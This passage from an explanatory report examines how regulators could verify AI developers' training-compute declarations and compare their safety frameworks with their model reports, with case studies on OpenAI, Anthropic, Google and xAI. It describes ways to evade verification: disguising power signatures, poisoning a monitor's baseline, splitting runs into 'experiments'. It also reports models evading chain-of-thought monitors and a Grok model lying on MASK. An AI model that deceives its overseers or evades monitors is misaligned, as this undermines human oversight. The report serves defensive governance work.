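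President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the proposal never became a final rule. As a result, nobody knows how accurate the six-month plans would have been, or what the bureau would have done about a company whose plans kept changing.

### California's trigger

California's SB 53 also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but it doesn't require companies to report their compute to the state. The threshold determines which developers must follow the law's rules on matters such as safety frameworks. These rules apply to a developer that "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model and has used, or intends to use, more than that amount. A company that starts a run that large is covered from the first day, when it has used almost no compute. A company that has only planned such a run isn't covered yet, though in the EU it might already have to notify.

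Suppose the developer in the example used 50,000 chips instead of 5,000. Its plan would be 8.9×10²⁵ operations, below California's threshold, and the finished run would use 1.3×10²⁶. The law would apply from day 40, when the developer decided to extend the run, not from day 56, so the date again depends on when the developer changed its plan. This makes no difference to a company that has already trained a model above the threshold, because the law already covers it, but a newcomer would have reason to be vague about how long it meant to train.

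The two laws also define training compute differently. SB 53 includes the original run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but its definition does not mention synthetic data. A developer could therefore truthfully give European and Californian officials different totals for the same model, so anyone comparing them needs to know which law's definition was used for each.

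## Verifying reports of training runs

An official who receives a training compute figure from a developer wants to know whether the report is correct, meaning that the declared chips ran the declared computation, and whether it is complete, meaning that no other large run took place. The official could repeat the declared run from start to finish and still learn nothing about an undeclared one.

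Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the work into four tasks. They had treaties between rival states in mind, but a regulator checking a company would face the same tasks:

- **1A:** confirm that each declared use of the chips happened as described.
- **1B:** confirm that the declared models, data and code have the properties the rules require.
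- **2A:** confirm that known data centres did no large undeclared work.
- **2B:** confirm that there are no hidden data centres.

A developer that wants to hide a training run will use whichever method the verifier is least likely to detect. If the verifier would catch 99% of false declarations but only 20% of hidden data centres, its chance of catching a careful cheat is about 20%.

### Counting chips and chip-hours

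The developer starts by declaring how many AI chips it has, where they are and what they did. Inspectors can count the chips in a building and check their serial numbers without seeing any code, and cameras can then show whether anyone adds or removes chips. Inspectors can't learn from these checks what the chips computed, or whether the developer has more chips elsewhere.

A verifier can find undeclared chips by tracking chips through the supply chain, starting at the factories. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend this over trying to spot secret data centres, because few companies can make advanced chips and a data centre can look like any other industrial building. If sales records show that 8,000 chips went to a developer that declares 5,000, the verifier can see that 3,000 are unaccounted for, which inspecting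 the declared chips would not reveal.

The verifier then checks whether the declared work accounts for the time the chips were running. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting. One version converts declared operations into chip-hours:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

The developer's 70-day run on 5,000 chips used a total of 1.26×10²⁵ FLOP, or about 1.3×10²⁵. Each chip can perform at most 3.56×10¹⁸ operations an hour. The verifier examines a 100-day period and assumes that a well-run training job reaches 45% of that peak.

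| Item | Chip-hours, in millions |
|---|---|
| Available: 5,000 chips for 100 days | 12.0 |
| Training run of 1.26×10²⁵ FLOP, at 45% utilisation | 7.8 |
| Serving customers | 3.0 |
| Idle for repairs | 0.4 |
| Unexplained | 0.8 |

At 45% utilisation, the unexplained hours could have produced about 1.2×10²⁴ FLOP, an eighth of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If the other entries are true, these chips therefore did not carry out a second run above the threshold in those 100 days. Most of the unexplained hours in fact went to the reported run, which took 8.4 million chip-hours because the chips reached only 42% utilisation.

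The verifier assumes a high utilisation because a lower figure would leave room for secret work. If it assumed 35%, it would attribute 10.1 million chip-hours to the run, and a developer that actually reached 45% could use more than 2 million of them secretly. But a generous margin for honest developers becomes dangerous as data centres grow, much as measurement error does as plutonium plants grow. With 100,000 chips and the same proportions, the unexplained hours could have produced 2.4×10²⁵ FLOP, enough for two runs above the threshold.

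The entries can be checked against other records. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company's invoices will show the hours, since the industry normally bills by the chip-hour. If it owns them, an electricity meter can show whether they were running. The 0.4 million idle hours amount to all 5,000 chips sitting idle for 80 hours, and a meter that shows full power throughout would disprove that. Invoices and meter readings show roughly how much the developer computes but nothing about its code or data.

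A developer can also declare more work than it did, for example by reporting the same run twice or submitting code with calculations it never performed. Even an honest report may not match the chips' activity. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run declared at 10²⁵ FLOP in which the chips performed 1.5×10²⁵ because they repeated calculations to save memory. Providers don't have to count such repeats in their EU total, so a truthful notification could leave a third of the chips' operations unexplained.

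### Work outside the final run

Developers also use their chips to try out ideas on small models, generate data, test models and start runs that they later abandon. Suppose that in the same 100 days the final training run used 3 million chip-hours, customers used another 3 million, and research used the remaining 6 million. If the developer declares only the final run and the customer work, half its capacity is unexplained. That half could have produced about 9.6×10²⁴ FLOP, nearly enough for another run at the EU threshold.

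So even an accurate list of final runs can't show that nothing was left out, and the problem grows with the share of compute that goes to research. The developer also has to declare its experiments, including many that it may leave out of its EU total. This is a lot to ask, because a competitor could use a list of experiments to learn what the company is working on.

A developer could also split one large secret run into hundreds of small declared "experiments". Each would have to start from the parameters that the previous one produced, so a verifier could look for a chain by comparing the last snapshot of each experiment with the first snapshots of the others. But the developer might disguise it by slightly altering the parameters between experiments.

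### Detecting training from electricity use

During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls with each cycle. Chips that process customers' requests don't share a cycle, because the requests arrive at different times.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter on a building's power supply could detect this rhythm. In simulations where the operator did not try to hide training runs, their method detected at least 96% of them from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. They then tested eight ways of hiding the runs. The most effective, which drastically varied the amount of work in each cycle, escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but the method still detected at least 87% of these runs over a whole day.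 In small-scale training, this disguise also required 93–267% more compute to reach the same result.

The most useful finding is probably that a developer would have to double or triple its compute to hide a training run, which gives it less reason to cheat. But all the power data came from a model, not from a real data centre. The meter also detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other work with a similar rhythm sets it off.

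A sensor on each chip provides more detail. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power cable of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23.4 hours of current. He fitted a detector only to recordings of permitted work, which included no training. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When run continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among customer work, typically within three seconds.

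Earlier detectors were built from labelled examples of training, and some disguises defeated them. Kimpson reports that the detector in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) identified training with 97% accuracy, but caught only 48–88% of one disguised form until its developers added a second test. The detector in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026), which relied on the chips' own readings, fell from 98% to 43% in the worst case. A detector built only from examples of permitted work has an advantage because the operator has to imitate that work closely, rather than just make the training look like something else.

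Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is a good rate for one chip, but at the same rate 5,000 chips would send inspectors about 570 false alarms an hour. The rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single alarm. A real system could also wait until many chips raised alarms together. Kimpson tested only a small model, and did not test the monitor against an operator who adjusted the disguise after studying the detector.

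### Signed records and sampled re-runs

None of these measurements shows that the declared run produced the declared model. To check that, the verifier needs a record of the run that the developer can't rewrite later. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing one number in the file changes the hash, and nobody can recover the contents from the hash. A developer can therefore give a regulator hashes of its data and code while keeping both secret.

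Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose signed records of the data, code, software versions, settings, chip type, and start and end times, all tied to the hash of the finished model. The design builds on signing tools that programmers already use, but the paper includes no measurements. A signature identifies who made the record and shows that nobody has changed it since. It can't show that the record was true when it was signed, because a developer can sign a false list of data.

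Re-running parts of the training tests whether the record is true. The procedure has five steps:

1. The developer divides the run into short segments and saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the model and the state of its training, at each boundary.
2. It gives the verifier hashes of all the checkpoints and of the order in which the model received the data.
3. The verifier then picks segments at random.
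4. The developer hands over the checkpoints and data for those segments, and the verifier recomputes the hashes to confirm that these are the originals.
5. The verifier repeats the training from the start of each segment and compares the result with the checkpoint at its end.

The hashes in step 4 must match exactly, but the models in step 5 usually won't, because the same chips can round numbers slightly differently each time. The verifier has to decide how large a difference to accept.

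If a developer invented a share s of the segments, and the verifier checks k of them, the developer escapes with a probability of at most

(1 − s)ᵏ

If a developer invents a tenth of the run and the verifier checks ten segments at random, the chance of missing the invention is 35%. To catch 95% of such developers, the verifier has to check 29 segments. If the 70-day run consisted of 10,080 ten-minute segments, re-running 29 of them would take just under five hours on all 5,000 chips, or about 20 days on 50 similar chips if the work could be spread over so few.

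Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tried this on three kinds of small model. When a tenth of each run was faked and they checked ten segments, 31–49% of these runs passed, roughly as the formula predicts. With three-tenths faked, 2–4% passed, and with half faked, none did. The test wrongly rejected no genuine runs for two kinds of model and about 3% for the third, an image classifier whose results varied more between runs. That model needed a loose tolerance, and one segment passed although the developer had computed only 35 of its 50 steps.

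They also tested whether statistics the developer reported could replace the re-runs. The fakes contained statistics copied from genuine training, and the detectors were little better than chance at telling the fakes from honest runs.

The largest model tested had about 500,000 parameters, which is tiny compared with commercial models. Re-running the sampled segments took under 1.5 seconds, but the whole procedure took 1.5–2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mainly because the verifier first did a complete run of its own for comparison. That would be far too expensive for a leading developer's model, so a practical scheme would have to set its tolerance without a complete comparison run.

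The timing of the random draw also matters. Nguyen and colleagues saved storage by letting the developer delete most checkpoints after each pass through the data, once the verifier had drawn its segments from that pass. But a developer who knows that the verifier has finished drawing can safely fake the rest. Under the protocol in *OVIG* (2026), the developer commits to every segment's endpoints after training, before anyone draws the sample. This closes the gap, but the developer has to keep all those endpoints until the draw. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes how to reduce storage by keeping only the boundaries of blocks of work and recalculating what lies between them.

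Someone could also cheat by joining segments of different runs. A random sample would probably miss the few places where the segments meet, so the verifier should check that every segment starts where the previous one ended. This check needs only the hashes. Baker and colleagues list further safeguards, such as testing whether the model has memorized the data it was trained on most recently, but warn that someone may invent new attacks.

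A cryptographic proof could in principle replace re-running the training and keep everything secret. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), such a proof can certify that each training step used the committed data and model. But proofs take a lot of computation, so the natural place to start is fine-tuning that changes only a small add-on to a fixed model. Proving a complete training run would be much harder.

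### Trusted execution and tamper-resistant hardware

A chip could instead produce the signed record itself, using a trusted execution environment, a protected mode in which the machine's owner can't read or alter a program while it runs. The hardware signs a statement of which software it loaded, and an outsider can check the signature against the manufacturer's keys. The verifier learns that an approved training program ran on a genuine chip, without seeing the model or the data.

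Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that confidential computing slowed training on eight Nvidia B200 chips by 10–13%, which would add a week or more to a 70-day run. The slowdown was about 1–3% for well-configured systems that answered users' requests. For the same kind of work on the older H100, Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a slowdown of 4–8%. Asad and Grunseid work for a company called Confidential.ai. They measured speed on a single machine and did not test security or the links between machines that a large run needs.

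The security of this technology is doubtful. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of it, and expect determined states to get past the protections in current AI chips. Even a perfectly secure chip signs statements only about itself. A developer could also run secret work with the protection turned off, unless the chip refuses to start without it and records everything it runs.

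*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors it. The second processors could combine their records to certify that training a model took fewer than a stated number of operations, without disclosing the exact figure. They could also certify that a particular set of chips had never trained a model above the limit, which would rule out unreported training runs above the limit on those chips, but not on others. If someone tried to open an enclosure, it would erase the keys needed to sign such statements.

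The factories would need checking as well. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest taking apart about one finished device in a thousand. If someone had slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, this would have a 63% chance of finding at least one.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the data centre's outside connections instead. A device would hash everything that enters or leaves and give the verifier only the hashes. The verifier could later demand the data behind any hash and have a secure facility check that the declared work explains it. If the operator had misreported one in every thousand records, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching the misreporting. The device wouldn't stop a secret run inside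 the building, but would make it hard to send the resulting model out by cable. Nobody has built the device, though its designers think a small team could make a demonstration version in a few months.

### What a plan filed in advance adds

Suppose a developer files a plan on 1 March to train a model on 5,000 chips for 55 days, starting on 1 April. The verifier knows what pattern of power use to expect and when the training should stop. If the chips are still training on day 60, the verifier can ask why while everyone remembers and the logs still exist. Without the plan, it could only compare the chips' activity with an explanation the developer wrote afterwards to match that activity.

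Before the run begins, the verifier can also supply random numbers that fix the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. The developer then can't prepare a fake record in advance, and would have difficulty constructing one later that follows the prescribed order. This doesn't work when the model generates its own data during training, because no one can fix the order of data that doesn't exist yet.

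A plan only helps if its description of normal activity is complete and honest. Kimpson tested what happens when the recording of permitted work is wrong. When he left out idle time, the monitor raised an alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, so an inspector would notice the mistake at once. But when he added 18 five-second windows of training (90 seconds in total) to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one form of hidden training altogether and raised no false alarms to reveal the problem. Testing the monitor with undisguised training would not have revealed the fault either, because it still flagged more than 99% of that.

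Vague plans have a similar weakness. If a developer reserves 40% of its chips for "research", almost any use of them will match the plan. A plan also won't reveal a run on undeclared chips.

### How ready the methods are

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart published rough estimates of how feasible each method was and how long it would take to develop.

| Method | Feasibility | Development time |
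|---|---|---|
| Counting chips during inspections | High | Under 1 year |
| Detailed registry of training runs | High | Under 1 year |
| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Comparing power use with recorded patterns | High | Under 2 years |
| Re-running parts of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Sealed enclosures with a monitoring processor | Medium | 2–5 years |

Two years later, the estimates look about right for the simplest methods and optimistic for power monitoring. Inspectors could start counting chips and collecting records now if the law let them. The 2026 tests of power monitoring were promising, but one used a single chip and the other used simulated data. Re-running training has worked on very small models, and the overhead of trusted execution has been measured on one machine. It would be premature for a regulator to rely on any of these methods to rule out a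 secret run by a company trying hard to hide it.

### Cost, secrecy and scattered chips

Replacing the world's AI chips with secure ones would be extremely expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that 4 million H100s, at $30,000 each, would cost $120 billion. External meters and sensors are cheaper because inspectors can add them to existing data centres. A regulator could start with one per rack of machines and accept less precision. For now, staffing may be a tighter constraint than cost, since the EU's evaluation unit is small and re-running segments of training requires specialists.

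Companies will also object to handing over their models and code, even in part. To address this, the re-runs could be done in a building that both sides guard. The verifier supplies and secures the computers, so it can trust the results. The developer controls the exits and cables and lets out only an agreed answer, such as "pass" or "fail". This is more convincing than a promise of confidentiality, but someone has to build the facility and equip it with chips similar enough to the developer's to reproduce the original results.

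Millions of chips already in use have no special security. Inspectors can register them and monitor them from outside, and Aarne and Petrie think that consumer graphics chips could probably be exempt. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require owners to switch off any AI hardware whose use nobody can verify well enough. Inspectors can easily check that a chip has no power, but switching it off also stops any useful work, so this looks like a measure for an emergency.

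Chips spread across many sites are harder to check, because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites. Suppose a company uses 30 sites with 1,000 chips each, and at every site a tenth of the chip-hours over 100 days are unexplained. The unexplained chip-hours at each site could have produced only about 4×10²³ FLOP, which an inspector might reasonably ignore, but all 30 sites together could have produced 1.2×10²⁵. The verifier therefore has to add up the unexplained chip-hours across all the sites and every cloud company the developer uses.

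Scher and Thiergart's preferred remedy is to limit how much data can pass between small groups of chips, perhaps 128 in each. Answering a question in text requires little communication between groups, while training a large model across them requires a lot. They rated the limits highly feasible within a year. But the limits could also block permitted uses such as generating video, and better methods of distributed training may eventually need so little communication that the limits no longer work.

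For undeclared chips, the verifier may have to depend on people who know about them. According to Baker and colleagues, the published lists of contributors name 287 people for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. A company would struggle to keep a secret among that many people, but a careful one would tell far fewer. Companies will also need fewer people for a training run as AI takes over more of the engineering.

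## Safety frameworks compared with what developers report

To check whether a developer kept a promise to test a model for dangerous capabilities before selling it, the recipient has to compare the developer's safety framework with its model reports. Chip-hours and power readings can't show this, though they help a verifier work out how much computing the developer did. Until recently, a developer that departed from its framework risked little more than criticism. California's SB 53, in force since the start of 2026, made following the framework a legal duty.

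### How California makes a developer's own plan binding

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places most of its duties on large developers, which are companies that cross the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and, with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. A large developer must write a framework, publish it on its website, comply with it, and produce several other records.

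| Record | Kind | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Plan | Reviewed at least once a year | The public |
| New version after a material change, with the reason | Plan | Within 30 days of the change | The public |
| Transparency report on each new or substantially modified model | Outcome | Before release or at the same time | The public |
| Summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Outcome | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
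| Report of a critical safety incident | Outcome | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same office, or another suitable authority in an emergency |

The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the risks of using its own models internally. The Act sets no minimum standard for any of them, so what can count as a breach depends on the developer's wording. Suppose one developer writes that an outside evaluator will test every model for at least ten days, and another writes that it may seek outside advice. If neither brings in an evaluator, only the first has broken its framework. OpenAI's framework for this law is worded much like the second developer's, stating that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts".

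The transparency report must summarise the risk assessments made under the framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps the company took to fulfil the framework. A system card can contain all this. The summary of other steps is the most useful for finding deviations, because the developer must go back to its plan and report how it carried it out.

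The rule on changes is weaker. Read literally, it would let a developer loosen a testing requirement on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the new framework on 31 March. Until then, outsiders would compare the model report with a plan the developer had already dropped.

The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how a developer manages it, and, for large developers, about compliance with the framework. It exempts a statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so an executive who sincerely says that the company follows its framework may still be liable if nobody checked. The California State Assembly listed this exemption among the amendments that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million.

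One objection is that a ban on false statements encourages silence, since a company that never discusses catastrophic risk can't misstate it. Companies must publish the transparency report, which limits the problem. But interviews, blog posts and answers to journalists are voluntary, and lawyers may well advise against them.

Penalties depend on severity and are now capped at $1 million per violation. They apply to a missing or inadequate document, a false statement, an unreported incident or a failure to follow the framework. Only the Attorney General can sue, so an advocacy group that discovers a breach can only publicise it. Employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents may report violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not retaliate. An engineer who works on training but not on safety has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

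Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must explain each redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later ask to see what they removed.

### The European and New York rules

The European Union's Code of Practice is voluntary, but a developer that signs it commits to a framework and to a Model Report on each model with systemic risk. The framework must be "state-of-the-art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice (quoted in METR, 2025). Although vague, this standard gives the AI Office grounds, which California's Attorney General lacks, to object to a framework that commits the developer to almost nothing.

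OpenAI's framework describes how the company intends to meet the Code. OpenAI commits to documenting why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning might no longer hold. Anyone with access to those conditions can later check whether any of them has occurred, without having to decide whether the original judgement was right.

OpenAI will update a Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. For its most capable models, it will also consider an update every six months, but it won't consider one necessary if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. This lets OpenAI rely on a plan instead of providing a record of outcomes. If the release slips by three months, the old report could stay in place all that time, so a recipient should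 write down the expected release date and ask again when it passes.

OpenAI describes its published document as a summary of the framework it maintains under the Code, so the AI Office may be able to check the company's conduct against more detailed promises than the public can see.

New York's RAISE Act, which applies from 2027, also requires developers to publish frameworks and follow them. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that legislators let companies decide what the frameworks contain and check their own compliance because nothing else could pass.

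### How Anthropic grades itself

Anthropic separates its Roadmap of goals from its Risk Reports more clearly than any of these laws requires. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy introduced both documents and took effect on 24 February 2026. The company publicly grades its progress on the Roadmap.

Anthropic announced its first grades on 2 April, reporting that it had achieved two Roadmap goals. It had launched a set of planned "moonshot" research projects and completed an internal report on how new data retention policies could improve its safeguards. Both goals are easy to grade because it is clear when each has been met. But launching a project only begins the work, and outsiders can't read the internal report to judge its quality. Anthropic has replaced the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects now under way, and its grades for those will be more informative about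 the Roadmap than the first two.

On the same day, Anthropic issued version 3.1 of its safety framework, which clarified one of its thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In version 3.0, the threshold referred to AI compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers had noticed that this could mean doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities or only doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic said it had meant the overall rate. That threshold is harder for a model to cross, because progress also depends on computing power, so doubling researchers' productivity would probably speed up progress by less than a factor of two. Anthropic published a marked-up copy showing the change.

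Version 3.2 followed on 29 April. It lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose its directors, request outside review of Risk Reports.

Anthropic's log also includes a commitment that the company kept. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026. The policy then in force required the company to make a case about this risk only if a model crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but conceded that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Because Anthropic had promised the report either way, publication did not depend on that judgement, the kind Karnofsky described making under pressure.

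The log is less reassuring about what happens after a deviation. The review of October 2024 that disclosed the late evaluation also disclosed three other shortfalls:

- Anthropic had replaced the tests of autonomy named in the policy without amending the policy, which on one reading it should have done.
- Some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it try several times.
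- In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the safety margin that the policy mentioned.

Anthropic judged that none of these deviations posed more than minimal risk. It responded to the omitted techniques by starting to track such gaps systematically. In the other three cases, including the late evaluation, it changed or clarified the policy. That may have been sensible each time, since Anthropic said its methods couldn't predict the safety margin with confidence. But a company can also eliminate deviations by rewriting its plan to match its practice, though Anthropic keeps the old versions public.

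### OpenAI and the missing safeguards

Most of the disputes about frameworks in 2026 began with the Midas Project, a non-profit that Gallagher writes for and that campaigns on the conduct of AI companies. Its accounts are detailed, but it is an advocate, so what the companies themselves wrote also matters.

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programming. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* says this was the first launch OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, "activating the associated safeguards". That phrase doesn't specify which safeguards OpenAI activated, or when. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, lists some of them. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, and automated monitors send suspicious traffic to a less capable model.

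These measures guard against people who misuse the model, but the dispute concerned safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), published in Fortune, the framework also calls for protections that stop a high-risk cyber model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without these protections.

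OpenAI replied that Midas had misread the framework, but admitted the wording was "ambiguous". The company said it had intended the extra protections only for models that combine high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work towards a goal for a long time without help. It pointed out that it had explained this in the safety report released with the model.

Gallagher adds details that weaken the reply. In the same report, OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard, and it has no robust way to evaluate long-range autonomy. She also notes that outside commentators Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

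By OpenAI's own account, the plan was ambiguous. The company published its interpretation only when it released the model, and by then it knew which safeguards it had and which it lacked. Even if the interpretation is honest, it deserves limited trust. The same would be true of a clinical researcher who explained what "pain" meant only in the final article.

OpenAI also handled two similar uncertainties in opposite ways. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold in cybersecurity, but treated it as High. It also could not test robustly for long-range autonomy, but there it went ahead without the safeguards. When nobody can reliably make the finding that triggers a safeguard, the safeguard applies only if the company chooses caution.

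### OpenAI and the missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework and designated it as its framework under California's AI safety law, SB 53. It released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reported that none of the three system cards assigned the model a risk tier in any of the framework's four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times during the year.

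In the framework, OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". It defined no tiers for harmful manipulation, called most of those for loss of control exploratory, and tied no specific safeguards to any of them. It also did not explicitly promise to publish a tier for each model. The article overstates the framework when it says OpenAI committed to giving each new model a tier from one to three in every category, with particular safeguards attached to each tier.

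OpenAI's framework states that the company currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control, as well as from cyber offence and weapons. SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish a summary of the assessments made under the framework and their results. There should therefore be a record of a loss-of-control assessment of Astra, unless one was neither appropriate nor practicable, which OpenAI has not claimed.

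Astra's system card omits the tier number for cyber offence, but this makes little practical difference because a reader can nearly work it out. OpenAI reserves Tier 3 for a model that, given tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human intervention. OpenAI describes its finding about Astra in almost the same terms, and it gave the model the highest cyber rating under the older Preparedness Framework.

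According to Midas, the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control. One mark of Tier 2 is that a model can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. In the Astra system card, OpenAI reported that models of this class could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers instructed them to. It also found Astra less likely overall than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety and security restrictions. A tier would record whether that evasion of monitors counts as reliable, which an outsider can't judge from the card.

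OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it complied with SB 53 and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. That doesn't explain where the assessments are. They could be in the Model Reports written for Europe, in which case the Californian record is incomplete. If OpenAI never did the assessments, it did not follow the practice it described. The evidence so far shows that a record is missing. Requesting the dated loss-of-control assessment of Astra would settle whether OpenAI also failed to follow its plan.

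Even a successful case would cost the company little. The Act doesn't define what counts as one violation, so the maximum penalty would be $3 million if a court counted each of the three releases, or $9 million if it counted every missing tier in the three categories that have them.

### Google's update and xAI's threshold

The next two allegations come from Gallagher, who quotes Google's framework and summarises xAI's. On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model that reasons at length before answering. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google had committed to running new safety evaluations whenever an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

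When asked whether Google had published any safety evaluations of the updated Deep Think, a spokesperson replied that it ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. In a second reply, Google said it had conducted further safety evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and that for seven days the public therefore had access to a frontier model that had no report of its own.

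The timing supports that inference but doesn't prove it. The two scores also overstate the improvement somewhat, because one comes from a mode that thinks for a long time and the other from a model that doesn't. Even so, it would be hard to argue that performance had not materially increased. If Google's second statement is correct, it kept its promise to evaluate, and only the record is missing. If it ran the extra tests only after the launch, it broke the promise. The date of the tests and the name of the snapshot tested would resolve most of the uncertainty, but Google gave neither in the replies that Gallagher reports.

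The episode also shows how much SB 53 leaves to developers. They must publish a transparency report for a "substantially modified" model, but each large developer explains in its own framework how it decides when a modification is substantial.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a full framework in August 2025, six months after the deadline it had set itself. It undertook not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of whether models contradict what they believe when put under pressure. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. The company's explanation was that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

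This is the clearest broken plan of the five. As Gallagher describes it, the threshold had no exception for coding models, and xAI cited such an exception after it had already released a coding model. She reasonably objects that coding models often act on a computer with little supervision, so dishonesty may be more dangerous there than in conversation. The release could not have breached SB 53, which was not yet in force.

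Another xAI model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, later scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it is below the limit only if it is the rate of lying. On a test of 1,000 questions, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so we can't conclude from a score of 49% that the true rate is under the limit. The auditors in Gujarat also reported many readings just under a limit. One such score is a good reason for someone else to repeat the test, though it is no evidence that xAI did anything wrong.

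xAI was easy to catch because it had committed to a number. Had it promised to "consider honesty before deployment", the release of Grok Code Fast 1 would have broken nothing.

### Two frameworks at one company

The dispute over Anthropic concerns which of its plans is binding. The company endorsed SB 53. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it, instead of submitting its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. In Gallagher's account, the compliance document is much thinner and defines risk tiers without binding the company to any safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic also removed the voluntary policy's commitment to pause.

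Anthropic changed its plan openly and explained why, as the Oxford team asked medical researchers to do, so neither step is a broken promise. The new promise is still weaker than the old one. Gallagher considers this the most important of the cases because an auditor checking Anthropic against its compliance framework would probably find that it had complied. Two other critics, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, had predicted in 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

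Keeping the voluntary policy separate from the legal framework can be defended. The Soviet bonus formula implies that a heavier penalty for missing a target leads to lower targets. If SB 53 had made every sentence of the voluntary policy enforceable, Anthropic might have deleted the ambitious ones, and the public would have learned less about its intentions. OpenAI also keeps two documents. It says that its legal framework applies the relevant parts of the older Preparedness Framework to specific regulatory obligations, while the Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond them. The drawback is that an ordinary reader may mistake a detailed voluntary policy for an enforceable one.

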